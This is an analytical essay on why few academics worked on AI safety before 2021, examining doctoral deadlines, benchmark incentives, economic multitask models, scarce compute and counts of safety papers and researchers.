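People who finished a US computing doctorate in 2024 typically took between five and six years, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. Courses and a qualifying exam take up part of the first year or two, which leaves about four years for research. In some other countries the whole degree takes three or four years.

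Students often say they need about three papers at major conferences, enough to fill the main chapters of a thesis. This evidence is anecdotal, and supervisors differ. ICLR's new limit of 20 submissions per author suggests that a few researchers write many papers each year, but it doesn't show how many a typical student writes.

Evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013, according to a study cited in *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016). But Smaldino and McElreath have only what they call substantial anecdotal evidence that hiring committees mainly count papers. They quote a tweet by Terry McGlynn, who had served on several such committees and didn't remember anyone looking at the candidates' papers.

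Most computing PhD graduates take their first job outside academia. The Computing Research Association's annual survey of North American departments has outcomes for 1,515 people who earned US computing doctorates in 2025. Of these, 61.7% took first jobs in industry and 32.2% in academia, and only 11 people were unemployed. The departments didn't know what happened to another 578. These figures cover all of computing. For AI-relevant doctorates, Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) puts the private-sector share at 70% in 2023.

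Few students go straight into a tenure-track university job, which can become permanent. The statistics centre's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex* shows that 56.5% of the 2024 graduates had a definite job, 19.6% had a postdoc (a temporary research post) and 22.0% were still looking. Universities accounted for 30.3% of the definite jobs, and 61.4% of those university jobs were on the tenure track, so about 10.5% of graduates (0.565 × 0.303 × 0.614) had a definite tenure-track job. Others will have found one later, usually after a postdoc.

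Competition for these posts may be growing. In the departments that reported every year, the number of computer science doctorates rose by 50.6% between 2020 and 2025. In the last year of that period, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6%, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. Departments expected to hire about 11.5% more of them the next year, so some of the fall may reflect unfilled vacancies. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) concludes that there are roughly enough new doctorates to meet demand for research staff at leading universities and companies, but that universities focused on teaching can't find enough people.

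So a student who falls short of three papers probably won't be out of work for long. The deadline matters most to the minority who want a university research post and to students whose supervisors won't let them graduate without the papers. Students heading for industry may still prefer benchmarked problems because a benchmark score is an easy way to demonstrate their skills. Fortune reports that companies want these graduates because those skills can lead to products that earn money.

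### Three papers in four years

Suppose a student has four years for research and needs three accepted papers. The numbers here are invented. A benchmarked project takes six months and has a 40% chance of producing an accepted paper in time. An unmeasured project takes a year and has a 25% chance. Each project succeeds or fails independently of the others.

If the student does eight benchmarked projects, the chance of exactly *k* acceptances is

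*P*(*k*) = C(8, *k*) × 0.4<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.6<sup>8−*k*</sup>

where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* projects out of eight. The easiest way to find the chance of success is to add up the ways of failing. The chance of no acceptances is 1.7%, of one 9.0% and of two 20.9%. These add up to about 32%, so the student has a 68% chance of getting at least three.

A student with four unmeasured projects needs at least three to succeed. The chance of exactly three is 4 × 0.25³ × 0.75, or 4.7%, and the chance of all four is 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, for a total of about 5%.

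The student could also do six benchmarked projects and one unmeasured one. The six alone produce three or more papers 45.6% of the time. They produce exactly two papers 31.1% of the time, and the unmeasured project then rescues the student in a quarter of cases, adding 7.8 points. The total is about 53%. The same method gives the other combinations:

| Benchmarked projects | Unmeasured projects | Chance of at least three papers |
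|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 68% |
| 6 | 1 | 53% |
| 4 | 2 | 35% |
| 2 | 3 | 17% |
| 0 | 4 | 5% |

The first unmeasured project lowers the student's chance of getting three acceptances by the deadline by 15 percentage points, which someone who cared a great deal about the problem might accept. The student can avoid this loss by doing benchmarked projects until the third acceptance and only then switching. The student has a 46% chance of having three acceptances after six projects, which would leave a year free (ignoring the wait for decisions). A deadline may therefore delay work on unmeasured problems more than it prevents it, provided the student still wants to do the work by then.

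The results depend heavily on the assumptions. This table changes them one at a time:

| Change to the example | Eight benchmarked projects | Four years of unmeasured projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 5% |
| Unmeasured projects also have a 40% chance | 68% | 18% |
| Unmeasured projects also take six months | 68% | 32% |
| One paper is enough | 98% | 68% |
| A student's projects all succeed or all fail together | 40% | 25% |

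Time matters more than the chance of acceptance here. Even if reviewers treated both kinds of paper equally, the student who worked only on unmeasured problems would have just an 18% chance, because four projects are too few. This weakens the case for blaming reviewers. A student without a benchmark may have to spend months collecting data and setting up baselines. But some unmeasured work, such as a short proof, is quick, and the student loses much less by choosing it.

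The number of papers the student needs matters even more. If one is enough, or if evaluators value one paper on a neglected problem as much as three on a benchmark, the student who does only unmeasured projects has the same 68% chance as the benchmark student who needs three papers.

The last row allows for the papers' outcomes being linked. Reviewers may reject every paper on a problem if they doubt that it matters, and accept them all if they become convinced. In the extreme case, the student with four unmeasured projects has a 25% chance of four acceptances and a 75% chance of none. This raises the student's chance of reaching three acceptances from 5% to 25%, because a student who expects only one acceptance on average benefits from more variable results. The benchmark student expects 3.2 acceptances and does better when results vary less.

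Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument, without the arithmetic, in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*. They think researchers who have to publish regularly choose projects that are unlikely to give a negative result, meaning a finding that a method does not perform significantly better than existing ones. They conjecture that this keeps many interesting ideas from being tried, but they give no data on abandoned projects. They also admit that they have had papers rejected by reviewers for uncompetitive results.

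Karl and colleagues also point out that researchers seldom reimplement and compare existing methods, though the field would benefit, because a new method is much more likely to be published. Such comparisons are fully benchmarked, so the pressure to publish may favour new methods over checks of old ones at least as much as it favours benchmarked problems over unmeasured ones.

### Rewarding one task and not the other

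A student may have to choose one whole project over another, but most researchers divide their time. Economists have a standard model for someone who has two tasks when an employer can measure only one of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces it with a dispute over tying teachers' pay to test scores. Teachers paid this way may work harder at the basic skills in the test, but they may also stop encouraging curiosity and clear writing. Some may cheat, as a South Carolina teacher did in 1989 when she gave her geography students answers to the state test.

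In a simplified version, a researcher puts effort *e*<sub>1</sub> into a benchmarked problem and *e*<sub>2</sub> into an unmeasured one. Each unit of effort brings a reward of *b*<sub>1</sub> or *b*<sub>2</sub>. The reward *b*<sub>1</sub> includes papers and job prospects. Nobody can pay for effort they can't measure, so *b*<sub>2</sub> stands for curiosity, or the conviction that the problem matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that teachers will teach some thinking skills without being paid extra for it. The cost of the effort is

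½*e*<sub>1</sub>² + ½*e*<sub>2</sub>² + γ*e*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub>

The squares make each further hour on a task more tiring than the last. The γ term links the tasks, so if γ is positive, work on one makes an hour on the other harder to spare, as it would for someone with limited hours in the week.

The researcher keeps adding effort to each task until the reward for a little more just equals its cost:

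*b*<sub>1</sub> = *e*<sub>1</sub> + γ*e*<sub>2</sub>

*b*<sub>2</sub> = *e*<sub>2</sub> + γ*e*<sub>1</sub>

Solving the two equations gives the effort on the unmeasured problem:

*e*<sub>2</sub> = (*b*<sub>2</sub> − γ*b*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − γ²)

Now let γ be 0.5 and keep *b*<sub>2</sub> at 1, so that the researcher's interest in the unmeasured problem never changes:

| Reward for the benchmarked problem (*b*<sub>1</sub>) | Effort on it (*e*<sub>1</sub>) | Effort on the unmeasured problem (*e*<sub>2</sub>) |
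|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.8 | 1.73 | 0.13 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 0 |

As the reward for benchmarked work rises from 1 to 1.8, total effort rises by 40% and effort on the unmeasured problem falls by 80%. Someone who looked only at total effort would think the rewards were working. This can happen even if nobody disapproves of the unmeasured problem or rejects papers about it.

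The result depends on the sign of γ. If γ is zero, the reward for benchmarked work, *b*<sub>1</sub>, has no effect on the other task. If γ is −0.5, effort on the unmeasured problem rises from 2.0 to 2.5 as *b*<sub>1</sub> goes from 1 to 1.8. γ could be negative in machine learning, because a student who trains models to set records also learns much about how they fail. The shortage of time probably matters more for a student with a year left, which makes γ positive, but the skills might matter more over a whole career.

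In Holmstrom and Milgrom's full model, an employer chooses the rewards, the measurements are noisy and the worker dislikes risk. One of their main results is that a flat wage can be best even when one task is easy to measure. In their example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. They assume the builder will do some work without a bonus and cares only about total effort, not how it is divided. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time. If a careless job is worthless, a flat fee is better, because the builder will then divide their effort as the homeowner asks.

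Some evidence from business fits the model. One set of studies that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite found that electronics firms were more likely to use their own salaried sales staff, rather than independent agents, when each person's sales were hard to measure. These studies don't show that scientists respond the same way. Machine learning also has no single employer who could lower *b*<sub>1</sub>. Conferences, supervisors, hiring committees and companies each control part of it, and a university that stopped counting benchmark papers might just disadvantage its students elsewhere.

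### Selection without calculation

A field can drift towards benchmarked problems even if none of its members think about their careers. Smaldino and McElreath show how this might happen, although they study careless methods rather than the choice of problems. They simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses and publish the positive results. None of them cheats. Each has an effort level from 1 to 100, and more effort makes its results more reliable but slows it down.

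The simulation begins with every laboratory at effort 75. Only a tenth of new hypotheses are true, and every laboratory detects a true one 80% of the time. Using Smaldino and McElreath's formulas, one can compare a careful laboratory with the most careless one possible:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study in a given round | 62.5% | 100% |
| Chance of a false alarm when the hypothesis is false | 5% | 67% |
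| Papers per 100 rounds | 8 | 68 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

At the end of each round, one laboratory closes, usually an old one, and a near copy of a productive laboratory replaces it. The replacement represents a successful professor's students setting up their own laboratories and working as they were taught. Over many rounds, effort falls and the share of false findings rises. Frequent replication, in which laboratories repeat published studies, slows the decline but doesn't stop it, even when half of all studies are replications and a failed one is disastrous for the original laboratory.

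*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* rebuilt Smaldino and McElreath's model without their involvement, though they later joined in discussing the results. In a 2023 correction, the two reported a coding error that affected the runs in which replication rates could evolve, and said their conclusions still held.

Smaldino and McElreath's empirical evidence comes from 44 reviews of published work in the social and behavioural sciences. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small, real effect. That chance did not improve between 1960 and 2011, though statisticians had been complaining about the problem since 1962. This would be expected if weak studies helped careers, but researchers could also have misunderstood the statistics or lacked money for larger samples. Smaldino and McElreath accept that the data can't show whether researchers deliberately chose weak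 methods to advance their careers or whether those who already used such methods were more likely to succeed.

The same process could affect which problems researchers choose. Suppose half the professors in a field work on benchmarked problems and half on unmeasured ones. Students keep working on their supervisor's kind of problem, and each group produces new professors in proportion to the papers it publishes. In the student example, benchmarked work produces 0.8 papers a year and unmeasured work produces 0.25. At those invented rates, the share of professors working on unmeasured problems would fall from 50% to 24% in one generation and to 9% in the next.

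Everyone in such a field could honestly say they were working on what interested them most. Interviews about motives would therefore show little sign of career pressure, even if careers had shaped the whole field. But students do leave their supervisors' topics, and a new topic may offer easy discoveries and attract outsiders. Selection also takes academic generations, so it can hardly explain a change as fast as the rush into deep learning after 2012.

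### Neglected problems in economics

Researchers can neglect problems that are difficult to measure even in fields without benchmarks. Akerlof (2020), in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, argues that economics rewards "hard" work, meaning precise work, and penalises "soft" work, so economists ignore important topics that they can't study that way. Journals can correct bad papers, but nobody is held responsible for these omissions.

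In *Sins of Omission*, the slides for an earlier talk, Akerlof (2017) called this a "multi-tasking problem", the term Holmstrom and Milgrom use. His main example is the financial crisis of 2008. Economists usually studied complications by adding them one at a time to a standard model of the whole economy, so that each paper had a clean message. But the crisis came from several complications interacting. Statistical work had little to offer either, because such crashes are rare and managers hid the risks they took. Akerlof concludes that economists had little incentive to predict a crash.

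The example is suggestive, but we are judging it in hindsight. If managers were hiding the risks and there were few past crashes to study, economists with perfect incentives might have missed the crisis too. An important problem can be neglected because nobody rewards work on it or because nobody knows how to make progress on it, and it is hard to tell from outside which is the cause.

Akerlof also describes how such a bias might last. People tend to adopt the beliefs of those around them, and researchers who decide on publication and promotion favour work like their own, so methods converge on "Do-What-I-Do" even without a shared test set. If he is right, removing benchmarks from machine learning wouldn't free students to work on whatever they thought most important, because reviewers would probably reward some other form of precision, such as proofs. That might suit researchers who study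 idealised agents mathematically, but it wouldn't help someone whose evidence is three ambiguous cases out of 200.

### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

The models so far have fixed rewards, but in Liu and colleagues' game between authors and reviewers, the rewards depend on what everyone else does. The field can settle into either exploratory research with careful reviewing or acceptance-oriented research with reviewers taking shortcuts.

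In their numerical example, an exploratory project takes resources worth 0.2 and an acceptance-oriented one 0.1, on a scale where an acceptance is worth 1. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, and reviewers who use shortcuts do the reverse. The tipping point again comes when a quarter of reviews rely on shortcuts, and it is that low because acceptance-oriented work takes fewer resources.

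The outcome depends on the field's starting conditions. Liu and colleagues tried 1,681 combinations of starting shares. When authors and reviewers adjusted equally fast, 532 combinations led to exploration and careful reviewing, and the rest led to the other outcome. When reviewers adjusted four times as fast as authors, 642 combinations led to exploration and careful reviewing.

Both outcomes produce the same number of accepted papers, but the total scientific value of those papers is 0.65 per submission in the exploratory outcome and 0.39 in the acceptance-oriented one. The difference follows directly from one of the illustrative assumptions, that an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6. When Liu and colleagues raised the 0.6 to 1.2, the acceptance-oriented outcome became the better one, at 0.78, and nobody's behaviour changed. The game therefore can't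 show that science suffers when authors write for reviewers, only that authors and reviewers would have no reason to change course if it did.

In another variation, Liu and colleagues let acceptance-oriented authors write two papers in the time an exploratory author takes to write one, the same ratio as in the student example. The exploratory outcome was then no longer stable, because acceptance-oriented work brought greater rewards even when every review was careful. They find that without this speed advantage, guaranteeing careful review for more than three-quarters of submissions would be enough to end the bad outcome, as long as the extra reviewing didn't come out of the volunteers' time.

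Exploratory work differs from work on unmeasured problems. A student can test a strange new idea on the photograph benchmark, or write a paper on AI safety entirely to please reviewers.

### Researchers without a deadline

Tenured professors have secure jobs, and many company researchers don't need a fixed number of papers to keep theirs. If deadlines drive students towards benchmarked problems, these two groups should choose problems without benchmarks more often than students do. Not all of the models predict this.

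In the multitask model, tenure is something like the builder's flat fee. It lowers the reward for benchmarked work, so a professor who is curious about an unmeasured problem should spend more time on it. In the student example, removing the deadline has less effect. At the invented rates, three papers take an average of 3.75 years on benchmarked problems and 12 years on unmeasured ones, so a professor who still wants frequent publications has a good reason to stay with benchmarks. And if selection is the main reason researchers work on benchmarked problems, tenure should change very little, because the people who get it were good at publishing on those problems and probably enjoy them.

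A simple comparison of professors with students would therefore be hard to interpret. If professors chose the same problems as students, that would be evidence against the deadline explanation but not against selection. If they chose different problems, that might be because they are older, better known or better funded. The two groups also write most of their papers together, so a professor whose student needs three papers effectively shares the student's deadline. Professors also have grant deadlines.

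Company researchers seem to care about performance as much as other researchers do. More than half of the later papers that Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read had a company author, and nearly all the papers appealed to performance, so company authors can't have differed much from the rest on that point, though performance covers more than benchmark scores. Companies also have commercial reasons to want high scores, since customers use them to compare models, so their researchers are not a good example of people free from incentives.

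A better test would follow the same people over time. If deadlines matter, professors should move towards problems without benchmarks in the years after tenure, and the change should be larger in papers they write without students. Another test would compare students who have three years of guaranteed funding with students who have five, ideally where a lottery decided who got which. If deadlines also explain who worked on AI safety, tenured professors should have been among the first academics to take it up, and students should have followed once the projects became quicker. Company researchers are a poor test because they usually have far more compute as well as weaker deadlines, and either could change which problems they choose.

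## How does scarce computing power change what academics study?

Academics usually have far less compute than the best-equipped companies. This could keep them on small benchmarks, where they can still compete, or push them toward problems without benchmarks. The evidence suggests that academics choose topics that need less compute, but it doesn't show whether those topics have benchmarks. A shortage of compute probably explains little of the neglect of AI safety before 2021, because much safety research needed hardly any.

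### What academics have

Researchers usually count compute in graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. For the newest survey, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 229 researchers, mostly academics, about 312 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. In each year, roughly half or more of the projects used one to four GPUs. The team also examined thousands of published papers and found a median of four GPUs but a mean of 46, because a few projects used far more than the rest. These figures are rough, because only about a sixth of the papers gave a number. The team also checked 140 papers against the survey answers, and in 65 cases the researchers had used more GPUs than the paper stated.

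An earlier survey, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), covered only academics. Its 50 respondents, from 35 institutions, were a small sample recruited partly through social media. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computers online. Some waited two or three days to use their university's machines, and longer before conference deadlines.

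Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. That is at least 25,000 times as many GPUs as the typical academic had. Universities have bought more GPUs, but not on that scale. Stanford's institute for AI, HAI, points out that Princeton announced it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000.

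The typical company researcher may not have much more computing power than the typical academic. Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed 312 language researchers in July 2021 for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023). Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight, while 15 people had about 86% of the total. They found no significant difference between academia and industry as a whole. But Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues found in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) that teams with company authors at NeurIPS 2021 reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. Both findings can be right if a few company teams have enormous clusters and most don't.

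Academic laboratories fell behind fairly recently in building the models that use the most compute. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 650 notable models and selected the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s.

### What four GPUs can do

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long academics would need to train well-known models from scratch, by timing a few training steps and extrapolating. The table shows their results for the Pythia family of language models on four A100s, a type of GPU common in universities. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training sets. The last column shows how many training runs would fit into 123 days, the median project length in Hao and colleagues' survey.

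| Parameters | Days for one training run | Complete runs in 123 days |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 41 |
| 410 million | 12 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 6 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 1 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 0 |

These times apply only if the researcher has found the most efficient software settings. With ordinary settings, the one-billion-parameter model takes 41 days instead of 18. Few academics can keep four GPUs for four months, so the last column is also optimistic.

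A paper on a new training method needs training runs for the method, the baselines and the ablations, and usually for some failed attempts. An academic could manage these runs with the smallest model and perhaps with the one-billion-parameter model, but not with anything much larger. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning, or adapting a finished model with a little more training, takes much less computing power than training one from scratch. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning a well-known language model on about 400,000 sentences took seven minutes on one GPU. Most of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run finished ones or train small ones. Only 17% trained even models of under a billion parameters from scratch.

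### Cheaper benchmarks or no benchmark

A student can train a small network on the photograph benchmark in hours on one GPU, and a good idea can still raise the score. On a benchmark for large language models, the score depends heavily on the size of the model, so a student with four GPUs is unlikely to set a record, however good the idea. Karl and colleagues argue that rewarding record scores therefore makes it harder for researchers with fewer resources to publish.

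A student who lacks the computing power for large benchmarks might turn to theory, to evaluating other people's models or to a problem nobody has measured, but could also choose a smaller benchmark. In the earlier example of a student who needs three papers in four years, unmeasured projects would become the better choice only if scarce compute cut each benchmarked project's chance of acceptance from 40% to about 11%. Even then, the student would do better with projects on a small benchmark if their chance of acceptance were still 40%.

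*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct evidence on researchers' choices, a 2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States. Over the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, although 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. They rejected projects more often for lack of data or people. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire someone, and only about a fifth would first buy compute.

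Researchers who have already moved to topics that need little compute seldom have to reject a project for lack of it, so the survey results do not necessarily show that compute matters less than people think. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita give this shift in topics as the key to their results. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". The survey may also be unrepresentative, since it drew 533 full or partial responses from a contact list of about 31,000 people.

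Across 25 subfields from 2012 to 2021, Besiroglu and colleagues found that a 10% rise in compute-related words in abstracts was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers written only by academics. Academics may have left these subfields, or companies may have entered and added papers. Many academics took up BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 for anyone to download. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Some work of this kind raises benchmark scores and some examines how the model works, so the count doesn't show whether scarce computing power pushed academics toward benchmarks or away from them.

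Some academics may have stopped publishing at the main conferences. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 computer science papers, using conferences outside AI to infer what would have happened without the rise of deep learning. They estimated that universities ranked 201 to 300 in the world published 14 fewer papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have, while the top 50 published 40 more. They attribute the gap partly to computing power, but companies and leading universities also had more data and were better placed to attract skilled people.

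Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in GPU use between evaluation papers and papers proposing new methods; only work on training models from scratch clearly used more. This suggests that academics are not turning to evaluation to save money on computing. Evaluation can also be expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that running SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, costs thousands of dollars for some models, and a study may need to test many models.

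Academics with few GPUs also seem to be at only a modest disadvantage if they stay with ordinary benchmarked work. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from three NLP conferences and compared those that reported their hardware. Between 2020 and 2023, the best-equipped fifth had 84% to 90% of the computing capacity but only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic and other differences, ten times the capacity was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. At ICLR, Hao and colleagues found that rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar.

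These comparisons probably understate the penalty, because they leave out projects that researchers never started or never finished. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment important to a project in the previous year. Reviewers had asked 30% for experiments they couldn't afford in the previous three years. About two-thirds of those who answered a follow-up question thought the criticism was unjustified.

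Scarcity probably moves more academics to problems with small benchmarks than to problems without a benchmark, since a small benchmark saves compute without adding to the risk of missing a deadline. This is a judgement, because none of these studies sorted topics by whether they had an accepted benchmark. A better test would follow applicants to a programme that awarded GPUs by lottery and compare what the winners and losers went on to study.

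### Safety research before 2021

Some safety questions did need a large language model. Researchers could hardly study whether a fluent system misleads its users, or how people might supervise it on work they can't check themselves, until a system could do such work. GPT-3 was the first model that made many of these questions practical to study, but few academics could use it at first. OpenAI opened it to approved applicants in June 2020 and kept a waiting list until November 2021. Users could send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back, but they couldn't download the model to examine its parameters. In 2022, one respondent to Gelles and colleagues' survey was still asking the government to provide an open version.

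But these restrictions can't explain much of what academics chose to study before 2021. GPT-3 and its terms of use didn't exist until 2020. Academics could download smaller language models, including BERT from 2018 and the full version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, from November 2019.

Many other safety questions needed little compute or none. A researcher could work out on paper when an idealised agent would let its owner switch it off. A simple program learning to move around a small grid on an ordinary laptop can show how a badly chosen reward leads to unwanted behaviour. Researchers could also study how tiny changes to a picture fool an image classifier, using the same small datasets as others in computer vision.

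The timing also doesn't fit the explanation that a shortage of compute kept academics out of AI safety. Academics came closest to matching industry's compute in the early 2010s, when they built most of the largest models. More of them should have worked on safety then if compute was the obstacle, but few did. As the gap widened, scarcity might even have drawn academics to safety by making theory and other work that needs little compute more attractive. Scarcity could explain why they left some safety questions to companies, but not why so few took up the questions that needed little compute. Compute may still have mattered indirectly, if experiments on small, weak models failed to persuade people that the danger was real.

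### Sharing models and machines

Academics have since gained access to much larger models. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, fine-tune or inspect a model without paying to train it. Hao and colleagues found that Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, was the most used in foundation model papers from 2022 to 2024. Open weights make many safety experiments affordable, but academics still depend on which models companies choose to release.

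Governments have also begun to share hardware. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing and data, supported about 900 research teams and educators in the first two and a half years of its pilot. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. Such programmes don't necessarily reach the researchers with the least computing power of their own. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of the users of national computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

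The clearest figures for safety research come from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that lends out a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs free of charge. By the end of 2024, about 350 researchers had used it to produce 109 papers, which had more than 4,000 citations in total (Center for AI Safety, 2024). Of these papers, 77 came out in 2024. They include work on attacks that get past a model's safeguards and on making a model forget part of what it has learned. Demand seems to have exceeded supply. According to the application form, Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, capacity is limited, places are primarily for professors and applications are closed.

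So by 2024, a lack of compute was probably holding back some academics who wanted to work on safety. The figures don't show how many of the 109 papers would have appeared without the cluster, or how many of the users were new to the subject. Interest in AI safety had also grown a great deal since 2015, so the cluster's popularity is weak evidence of what academics would have done with free GPUs then.

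## How few academics worked on AI safety before 2021?

Asking what kept academics out of AI safety makes sense only if few of them worked on it, and whether few did depends on what counts as AI safety. By the end of 2020, thousands of academics had published on making AI systems more reliable, fairer or easier to explain, but probably no more than a few dozen worked full-time on the alignment of highly capable systems. Both kinds of work were growing before 2021, and the sharpest change at the main conferences came between 2023 and 2024.

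### Counting broadly

The largest counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, and that yearly output grew by 315%. If output grew at a steady rate, about 14,000 of those articles appeared before 2021. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, or roughly 8,600.

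ETO produced these figures by training a program to imitate the judgements of staff who had labelled a sample of articles by hand. Safety here means getting AI systems to do their job in real use with few harmful side effects. That covers alignment, but also bias, explainability and robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or someone is trying to fool it). The definition leaves out most work on privacy, so an even broader one would give a higher count.

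The definition also excludes research agendas, and a paper that mainly reframes a problem is less likely to count. Much early writing on alignment was of this kind. The definition tends to leave out papers whose main evidence is benchmark gains, so these counts can't show whether safety researchers preferred benchmarked problems.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked only at technical work on robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and reward learning, in which a system learns what people want instead of being given a fixed goal. They ran a keyword search on a map of science that groups papers by their citations, and found 42 groups. They narrowed these to 13 by reading titles, then read a sample of abstracts from each and kept the eight groups in which at least 40% of the sample seemed relevant.

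These eight groups held 15,197 papers, under 1% of AI research. The map dates from before August 2021, so most of the papers must be from before 2021. In this table, the last column multiplies the size of each group by the share that Toner and Acharya judged relevant:

| Area | Papers | Relevant papers, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | 2,500–2,900 |
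| AI risk and the future of AI | 1,268 | 500 |

The last row is a ninth group, which they found along the way and left out of their total. It is the only group with much general discussion of AI safety or the dangers of very capable AI, and it also includes popular books and philosophy. It has about 4% of the relevant papers in the table.

The others may be relevant even if their authors never thought about safety in this sense. The most cited robustness papers showed that changes too small to see could make a program label a school bus as an ostrich. Someone could work on that problem for years out of curiosity, or to protect a product from attackers. Toner and Acharya were most doubtful about reward learning, because much of it seemed aimed at making robots more responsive to individual users.

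### Counting only alignment

People in the safety community have mostly counted researchers rather than papers. They estimate that about 30 people worldwide worked full-time on technical safety in 2017, about 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. These estimates include staff of companies and non-profits, so the number of academics was smaller. By comparison, 15,920 people submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2019, according to *Unintentional AI safety research*.

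The most detailed headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which lists 70 organisations doing technical safety work and estimates the size of each. The list includes nine university groups or individual professors that started in 2020 or earlier. Their estimated sizes add up to 84 full-time equivalent researchers, but most of these estimates are for 2025, and the groups were probably smaller in 2020.

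This method misses academics who work on safety without belonging to a group known for it. One academic complained that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, and that many others, including in universities, did safety work under another name. The list also has errors that inflate the count. For example, it includes Apart Research, a non-profit, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

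Counts of published papers also suggest that little safety work was done. In 2026 a team had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. Fairness, truthfulness, and reliability and explainability had separate categories, so only papers closer to misalignment or other dangers of advanced AI counted as safety. The model classified 35 of the 6,370 papers accepted in 2019 and 2020 as safety papers. The safety category included work outside alignment, and its largest topic from 2020 to 2022 was robustness against attacks. The model may have missed some early papers because they used terms that have since gone out of fashion.

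Counting only conference papers misses much of what alignment researchers wrote. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected 707 preprints, along with 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment. In a separate survey that year, about half of the alignment researchers who responded said the forum was the main place they shared their work. Including the posts would make the field look much larger but might not add many academics, who usually need papers more than posts.

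### Was academia already doing the work?

Gavin Leech argued that counts like these make safety look more neglected than it was. He compared the safety community associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, with everyone else in academic computer science who worked on AI, a group he put at 84,000 to 103,000 people. Even if only a tiny part of the academics' work was useful for alignment, it could add up to as much as the safety community's whole output.

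His estimate multiplies the number of academics, *N*, by the share of their work that is relevant, and then applies a discount:

useful academic effort = *N* × (*c* × *o* + *s*) × *l* × (1 − *d*)

Here *c* is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and *o* is the fraction of that work that also makes present systems safer. The share of AI work that aims directly to make present systems safer is *s*, and *l* is the fraction of both kinds of safety work that will also help with far more capable systems. The discount, *d*, adjusts for academics not trying to solve the alignment problem. Leech set it at 80%, so five hours of adjacent academic work count as one hour of work aimed at alignment.

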